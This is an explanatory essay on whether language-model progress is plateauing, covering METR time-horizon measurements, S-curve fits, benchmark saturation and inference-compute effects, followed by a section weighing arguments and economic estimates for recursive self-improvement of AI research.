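Since 2022, researchers and commentators have repeatedly predicted that language models would soon stop improving, but the best models have kept improving on the broadest measures available. Some of the forecasters were right that one way of training the models was running into limits, but developers found other ways. In February 2026, a team at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a curve in which progress had begun to slow in June 2025, but the next leading model was far above that curve.

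### Four forecasts and what followed

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns. Larger models predicted text better, but he didn't think this amounted to understanding, and he pointed to signs that size was helping less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates models by how long a person would need for the tasks they can complete. By this measure, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could do programming tasks of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

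The second forecast was about pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text collected mostly from the web. In November 2024, news reports claimed that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A month later Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told a conference that pre-training as researchers knew it would end, because computing power was growing but the supply of internet text was not.

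By then OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This training requires problems with checkable answers rather than more human text. Sutskever was talking about one method, and he expected others to replace it.

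GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, seemed to confirm his view of pre-training. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time and relied mainly on more pre-training. OpenAI charged 30 times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o, yet smaller reasoning models did better on mathematics and programming. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer API within five months. Many users expected GPT-5, released that August, to be a leap like GPT-4 and were disappointed, and commentators again announced a plateau.

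Language models did not plateau on METR's measure, the length of tasks they can complete. According to Lee, o1 could complete 40-minute tasks in December 2024 and GPT-5 could complete three-hour tasks eight months later, so the length doubled about every four months. GPT-5 may have seemed like a small step because developers were releasing models more often. GPT-4 came nearly three years after GPT-3, but OpenAI released o3, another strong reasoning model, only four months before GPT-5.

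The fourth forecast is about the supply of human-written text. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, expected developers to run out of high-quality text before 2026. Two years later they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved to be good training data and models could benefit from training on the same text several times. They estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, roughly what a model with ten trillion parameters would need if developers followed Hoffmann and colleagues' advice.

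It is too early to judge this last forecast, because the period it covers has only just begun. A shortage of text would limit pre-training, but developers can also train on text written by other models and on problems with checkable answers. Nobody knows how much of the shortage these substitutes will make up for.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, conclude that progress has passed every predicted plateau so far, though they accept that one could still come. This record should lower confidence in anyone who infers a limit on the whole field from a limit in one method. It is much weaker evidence that no plateau will ever come, because a series of premature warnings would look the same whether or not a later one turned out to be right.

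### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. To estimate it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do most of its tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success:

p = σ(β·(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x)).

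Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%. If β is 1, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t), so a model with a two-hour horizon completes 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be half an hour.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Using results up to April 2026, Poleg puts the doubling time of METR's measure at about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

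A two-hour horizon describes a model's performance on self-contained tasks, mostly programming, that a program can score. The human times come from people new to the project. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can do anything a person does in two hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that horizons in other kinds of work could differ by several orders of magnitude. Within the tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are too contrived, and the sample of human testers too small and biased, for the graph to provide much evidence about the future of AI.

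### An S-curve through 15 models

METR's graph is the best-known evidence against a plateau, so Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, asked whether the same data could support one. They took the 15 models that METR had counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve, or sigmoid:

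h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂),

where d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and position. An S-curve begins like an exponential. At its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, it stops getting steeper and starts to flatten. METR had argued that the inflection point of any such curve lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues found it in the past, on 6 June 2025.

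An inflection point at that date implies a fairly low ceiling of about four hours. METR estimated time horizons of about two hours for models released around then, and the curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for the shape. They treated progress as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning).

Base ability comes from pre-training and other ordinary training, while reasoning counts only for models trained to reason. Each follows its own S-curve. Because the two are multiplied together, a new technology can take off as the old one levels off, and the total can look like one uninterrupted exponential. Fitting the curves to METR's results put the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The first date fits well with the account that pre-training was reaching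 its limits.

The table shows how closely each curve matched METR's horizons. The last column is the square root of the error, assuming the horizons are in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning as S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning as flexible splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
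| Base and reasoning as exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve fits best by far, but the comparison favours it because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this error. METR's line instead minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon, and the three two-part models maximise the likelihood of the individual task results. The product of exponentials in the bottom row can copy METR's single exponential almost exactly by setting the reasoning term near zero, so its much larger error must come from how the researchers fitted it, not from its shape.

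Squared errors in minutes also give most of the weight to the newest models. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256 to the total squared error, while predicting eight minutes for a four-minute horizon adds only 16. The S-curve therefore mostly describes the last few models, and the middle of an S-curve can easily fit a few points that rise in a roughly straight line.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare the fits rigorously. They also note that every error in the table is in-sample, meaning they tested each curve on the same 15 models they used to fit it. A good in-sample fit doesn't show that a curve can predict how the next model will perform, and METR's exponential has the same weakness. Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth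 plausible.

The paper also proves a theorem about a simplified version of the model, in which capability is the product of several identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, all the curves grow exponentially, so their product does too. Each time a curve levels off, the product grows more slowly because fewer curves are still growing. With two curves, for example, the doubling time becomes twice as long once the first has levelled off. After the last inflection point, the product can rise by at most a factor of four.

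In this simplified version growth can only slow down, whereas METR's doubling time has shortened. In the model fitted to the data, growth can speed up for a while because reasoning starts partway through. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of technologies. If researchers keep adding new ones, the last inflection point keeps moving further away. Ge and colleagues accept that the question then becomes whether another advance as large as reasoning will come, and that they can't answer it with their data.

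### The models that came next

The paper is dated 9 February 2026. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now estimates at about 12 hours, three times the S-curve's approximate ceiling. Lee reports that the estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR had also moved to a larger set of tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours, so the ceiling would be somewhat higher on the new scale. If Opus 4.6's horizon is actually about 5 hours, it might not have passed that ceiling.

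That defense is much harder to maintain after Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May with a horizon of 16 hours or more. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) notes that this is the upper limit of what METR could measure. In March, METR had corrected a statistical mistake, and this cut recent horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour and 16-hour figures already include the correction.

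These results also exceeded METR's original exponential trend, though it was still the better forecast. If the best model's horizon had doubled every seven months, starting from GPT-5's in August 2025, it would have reached five to seven hours by April 2026, depending on which of METR's two estimates for GPT-5 is used.

The two-part model's projections stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and level off soon afterwards, so the model has to be tested later. At the inflection point in June 2026, the reasoning term has reached half its final value, so its further growth could at most double the horizon.

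According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks in a November update and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The predicted levelling-off has not appeared so far, though four and a half months is a short test period.

METR says it does not fit S-curves because small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. Suppose two S-curves start along the same exponential, one with a ceiling of 100 hours and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. When the exponential reaches 5 hours, the first curve is at 4.8 hours and the second at 5.0. A measurement with an uncertainty interval as wide as Opus 4.6's could not tell them apart. When the exponential reaches 1,000 hours, the first is at 91 hours and the second at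 500. Early data from an S-curve therefore can't show where it will level off. This problem applies equally to predictions of a low ceiling and of no ceiling.

### Alexander's rule for mysterious trends

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses the Pennsylvania paper as his main example of a common mistake. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but denies that anyone can infer from this when it will happen. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for the growth of solar power, but both trends continued.

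Alexander thinks the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what drives it. For someone who doesn't know what drives it, he recommends Lindy's Law, under which a trend is expected to last about as long again as it already has. In the law's simplest form, the chance that a trend of age T ends within a further time t is t/(T + t). If the current era of AI began in 2019, it is seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22%, and the chance that it ends within seven is 50%.

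The rule is sound because someone who looks at a trend at a random moment in its life has an even chance of being in its first half, so half the time the trend will last at least as long again. The rule would also have been a reasonable guide to the earlier plateau forecasts. When Marcus wrote his essay, the trend was about three years old, so under the rule it had roughly a 60% chance of lasting another two years, which it did.

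The rule fails when the observer happens to come at the end of a trend, as Alexander's example of the airspeed record shows. By 1976, aircraft had been setting new records for about 70 years, so the rule would have given even odds of another 70, but the record set that year still stands. People also tend to ask whether AI has reached a plateau when a release has disappointed them, not at random times. Their disappointment is some evidence of a plateau, though it has been poor evidence so far.

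The choice of starting date matters even more. The chance of an end within two years is about 13% counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, but nearly 50% counting from the first reasoning model in 2024. Alexander's wording favours a late start, because he measures from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's doubling time shortened around 2023 or 2024. But the rule would then give the chance of any change in the trend, including a further acceleration.

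Alexander's list of mistakes is also one-sided, since he chose cases in which forecasters predicted a plateau too early. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and then levelled off around 2005. Someone who predicted that in 2004 would have been right, and would have had a reason, because faster chips were getting too hot. Alexander's strongest point is that anyone who predicts a plateau in AI should offer a reason of the same kind.

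### How a bounded test creates a false plateau

Many claims of a plateau are based on test scores, which can't go above 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The table uses the simplified formula from METR's method, p = h/(h + t), to show how a steadily improving model would score on two imaginary tests.

| Model's time horizon | Score on one-hour tasks | Score on 16-hour tasks |
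|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 6% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 11% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 89% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 94% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 97% | 67% |

The horizon doubles in every row. Gains on the easier test shrink from 17 points to 3, while gains on the harder test grow from 5 points to 17. A graph of only the easier test's scores would look like a plateau, even though the model is still improving at the same rate.

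Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, against the computing used in training. He fits an S-curve anchored on two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and takes the rate of improvement from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. The curve reaches 90% at about the computing he estimates for Claude 4.1. Ten times as much computing adds about three points, another tenfold increase adds less than one, and the curve levels off near 95%. He concludes that scale alone won't lead to human-level AI.

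The flattening is partly built into the method, because an S-curve must level off and a percentage score can't exceed 100%. With only two anchors, the data can't show much about where the curve ends. Small gains near the top of the scale can also matter, since going from 90% to 95% halves the number of wrong answers. Shukla's conclusion may still be right, since nothing here shows that scale alone will be enough, but MMLU-Pro scores could flatten in the same way however capable the models became.

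The same thing has happened to newer tests. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found that the top five models on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, scored within 1.3 points of one another, but their scores on graduate-level science questions differed by 9.1 points. The programming scores alone would have made the models look nearly equal.

Models have meanwhile made large gains on harder tests. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics, when it appeared in November 2024. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of a later, harder set. But a perfect score doesn't show that a model can do a mathematician's job. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) points out that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension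 test but were still useless for most tasks.

Time horizons have no upper limit, but they don't measure difficulty on a consistent scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, which may explain part of the acceleration on METR's graph but can't explain the rise from o1's 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

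Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, so nobody can properly establish that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. This objection fairly applies to the exact shape of a progress curve, but it matters less for whether progress has stopped, since we can judge that by whether new models can do things older ones couldn't.

### More computing at the time of use

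A model's score also depends on how many tokens it may use on a problem, and a low allowance can be mistaken for a limit of the model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave models far larger allowances than usual. The models could also submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the main runs they received feedback on whether each answer was correct. The table gives the average gains on the five main benchmarks. The last column shows the gain that the same slope would give for ten times as many tokens.

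| Benchmark | Usual and enlarged allowance (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
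| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The raw gain on TerminalBench looks negligible, but its allowance grew by only about a third, and all six models' scores were still rising at the end. HealthBench's allowance grew more than 600-fold and made almost no difference to scores. FrontierMath results varied widely between models, and the average comes from only 12 problems.

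Older models levelled off sooner than newer ones on FrontierMath, so their plateau was caused by their own limits rather than by the task. In a simulated 32-step cyberattack, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, both stopped gaining from extra tokens. Sonnet 4.5 was probably stuck, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

McFadyen and colleagues caution that a flat curve may reflect their test procedure, and that different tools or several parallel attempts might help where more tokens didn't. Their scoring also counted a problem as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct, so a person who needs one reliable answer would gain less.

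### The trend in late 2026

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks to get around saturation. It estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, much as Elo ratings are calculated from games among many players, so new tests can replace saturated ones without breaking the series. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In September 2026, Epoch estimated growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, and the rate from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year. Released models therefore show no sign of a plateau on this index, and little sign of acceleration since 2024.

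Progress inside Anthropic may be faster. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and reported in November that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Training compute hadn't grown faster than before, and METR attributed most of the change to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

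The result depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) concedes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR adds that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

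The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from how people use AI at work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on their own employees. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This finding covers only four months at one company, and employees may give the models different tasks as the models improve. But if the gap lasts, much of the progress on METR's graph doesn't carry over to real work.

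METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weaker at judgement than at programming, but showing that judgement has levelled off would take repeated tests on newer models.

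### Money, data and new methods

Rising cost is the most predictable obstacle. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, the most expensive training run would cost $1 trillion around 2035. Few companies or governments could pay for that, so spending growth will probably have to slow before then unless AI earns enormous sums. Slower growth in spending wouldn't stop progress by itself, because better methods, like Chinchilla's, get more from the same amount of computing.

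According to Alexander, forecasters who study the supply of chips, power and data centres generally think the current pace can continue for a few more years. METR saw no shortage of computing, data or ideas at Anthropic serious enough to hold back progress over the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation.

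The case for needing new methods is stronger for work that is hard to check. Reinforcement learning has driven the recent gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer within minutes. It is much harder to use when success is vague or takes years to judge, as with choosing a research direction. Developers might address this by having people or other models grade the work, or the skills learned on checkable tasks might carry over. If neither works well enough, models could keep improving at programming and mathematics while levelling off at work that depends on judgement, until somebody finds another way to train them.

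## Whether AI can improve itself without limit

People have so far found the new methods that keep language models improving. If AI systems did that research instead, each generation could help to build a better one, a process known as recursive self-improvement. No physical process can speed up forever, but this one might speed up for long enough to produce systems far beyond today's, or it might slow down as the remaining improvements became harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback probably isn't strong enough yet to sustain itself. However, their review includes one published estimate of how fast AI methods improve that would reverse this result.

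### The premises of an intelligence explosion

Good didn't specify in his 1965 argument how much better each machine would be than the one that designed it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as three premises. The first is that AI as intelligent as people will exist. The second is that if it does, AI more intelligent than any person will soon follow. The third is that if that happens, there will soon be a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allowed for exceptions, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

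The last step depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system 10% more intelligent than its predecessor can design a successor 10% more intelligent again, and so on, intelligence grows exponentially. It would still take 73 generations to grow a thousandfold, so an explosion also requires each generation to be short.

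Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, put the argument as a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

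Optimization power is the quality-adjusted design effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for the next unit of improvement. If a system with intelligence I does its own design work, optimization power may rise in proportion to I. If recalcitrance is constant, the rate of improvement is then k·I, where k is a constant, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, the rate becomes k·I², and the formula reaches infinity in a finite time. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

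Bostrom based the falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the last for the same effort, so each unit of improvement takes less effort.

### Thorstad's objections and some replies

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives good evidence for such rapid growth. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so his success is weak evidence of whether later gains stay proportionate. Some of his contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. The effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. Economists whom Thorstad cites estimate that the research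 needed to sustain it grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

Fast growth in the past is also a poor guide to the future. World population once grew so quickly that a well-known 1960 model projected an infinite population in 2026. The population is now about eight billion, and its growth has slowed.

Thorstad expects AI research to slow down because good ideas become harder to find. In medicine, for example, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. AI systems doing research might work faster and remember more than people, but they would still run out of easy discoveries.

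This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that self-improvement would slow down. When AI does the research, each advance also increases the amount of research it can do. The outcome depends on whether research grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

Another objection is that bottlenecks could limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but couldn't speed up the rest, the whole process would become at most ten times faster. That rules out unlimited acceleration unless AI takes over the last tenth too. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of research into one year.

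Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. But the result for chess and Go depends on the scale, because Elo ratings are logarithmic and a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in a player's odds of winning. There is no agreed unit for measuring how fast intelligence grows. A more useful question for self-improvement is how much extra research a better system gets done, which doesn't require such a unit.

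Thorstad also argues that growth meets physical limits and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Defenders of the intelligence explosion argument can accept that there are limits, since a limit a thousand times above today's level would still leave room for an explosion. Thorstad is right that Chalmers and Bostrom don't provide enough evidence for growth through several orders of magnitude. But he concedes that diminishing returns may not prevent a more modest advance beyond current knowledge, and an acceleration that lasted for only a few doublings would be much less extraordinary.

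### How the returns parameter works

Researchers use a parameter called r to compare the growth of research with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort to date doubles. Software is twice as efficient if it reaches the same capability with half the computing. If r is 2, doubling the total research effort makes the software four times as efficient.

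Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research per month. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the research goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of the first four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings (years) |
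|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | 53 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 |
| 1.3 | 12, 10, 9, 7 | 5.4 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With r at 0.7, the tenth doubling alone takes more than 14 years, so progress could look as if it had stopped. But under this formula, efficiency has no ceiling and keeps doubling.

With r at 1.3, each doubling takes about 85% as long as the one before, so an infinite number of doublings would take less than seven years in total. That is impossible, because a computation needs some minimum number of steps and a chip can perform only so many each second. Researchers might also run out of good ideas long before reaching such a limit, which would push r below 1. The formula shows that the acceleration must end, but it can't be used to predict when.

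Thorstad's example of Moore's law fits a high value of r. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5. Ideas therefore became much harder to find even though r was far above 1. The chips weren't doing the research, so effort grew only as fast as companies could pay for it, and chip performance didn't explode. This is a good answer to the claim that self-improvement must stop as ideas get harder to find, though r may be much lower for AI software than it was for chips.

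### Estimates for AI research

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a central value of about 1.2. This range includes both slow decline and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is 1. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which works if efficiency has been growing steadily. One estimate is that efficiency triples every year. The number of staff at leading AI companies and the computing available for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the two growth rates are equal.

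They don't assume that software twice as efficient does twice as much research. Instead, they follow the feedback in steps. More efficient software produces a more capable model, which adds to the company's research effort, which makes the software more efficient again. Growth keeps accelerating without more people or chips if

r × (research gain per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1.

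Based on past models, making software about 2.7 times as efficient, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale, adds an estimated 6.5 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. With r at 1, each point therefore has to add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Equivalently, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and gains of 15% per point compound over those 4.5 points to nearly double research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

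The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

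The result depends heavily on how fast AI methods are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list other researchers' estimates, which range from 1.5-fold a year for the first stage of training small models to tenfold a year for the whole training process. The estimate for the first stage of training the largest models is 2.5-fold a year. The table repeats their calculation for several of these estimates, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

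| Growth in efficiency per year | Value of r | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, a gain of 9% a point is already enough. Other uncertainties point the opposite way. The fourfold gain is self-reported and probably too high, and it covers only people's work, which is one part of research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now more than tripling and efficiency isn't, r is lower than 1.

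The 9% is also an average over more than a year, while the threshold applies to the newest models. If productivity rose by only 30% over the first eight points and then tripled over the last eight, the total increase would be about fourfold, but the recent gain would be about 15% a point, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

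### Computing and other bottlenecks

A million AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for chips to test their ideas. Epoch estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models it released. Much of the rest went into experiments.

Economists measure how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that research output R depends equally on thinking, L, and computing for experiments, K:

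R = (½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Thinking (L) and computing (K) both start at 1. If AI multiplies thinking by 1,000 and computing stays the same, research output rises about 266-fold when σ is 2 and about 32-fold when σ is 1 (taking the limit of the formula). When σ is 0.5, output roughly doubles, and even infinite thinking couldn't raise it past double. When σ is close to 0, output hardly changes, because thinking and computing have to grow together.

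Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their main model, thinking could easily replace computing power. When they accounted for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments on the most advanced models, their estimate fell to about 0. An intelligence explosion without extra chips is plausible on the first estimate and very unlikely on the second. Which estimate applies depends on whether researchers can discover better methods in small experiments or need to test them on models nearly as large as the best ones.

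Studies of past progress suggest that new methods have helped large models more than small ones, which is some evidence that large-scale testing matters. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this pattern, in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better methods add nothing until the developer gets more chips. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they could look for methods that work with the compute they have.

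Reliance on people can also limit AI's self-improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. Better technology can let AI do more work with the same computing power, or it can reduce the share of tasks that need a person. Greater efficiency alone eventually achieves little, because the tasks left to people limit overall progress. For growth to continue without more people, AI has to keep taking over those tasks. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

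Acceleration could also begin and then fade. AI is probably better at improving some parts of the training process than others, and some parts have little room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in spurts, with fast growth until the easier improvements run out.

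Shortages of computing power may ease if better AI earns more money, since companies can then buy more chips. This is another feedback loop, but a slower one, because factories, power plants and data centres take time to build. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Better data could settle much of the disagreement. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that experts disagree mainly because existing estimates rely on flawed data and models. A company could randomly give some research teams more staff or AI help and others more computing power, then compare their progress. That would be expensive, and a cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing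 power, or both.

### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these figures, and people still supervised the work. The company also said it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

The two findings are compatible. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the actual effect could be larger. METR later examined Anthropic's data and estimated that capability growth had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with an interval that included a doubling.

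A faster pace doesn't prove that the feedback sustains itself. Anthropic has been adding staff and chips, and a company could double its speed once with AI help without continuing to accelerate. Testing for self-sustaining acceleration would require holding staff and computing constant to see whether progress kept speeding up, and no company has done that.

Most other evidence about AI's contribution is also self-reported. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. But in a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but there is still no good reason to trust such impressions without other evidence.

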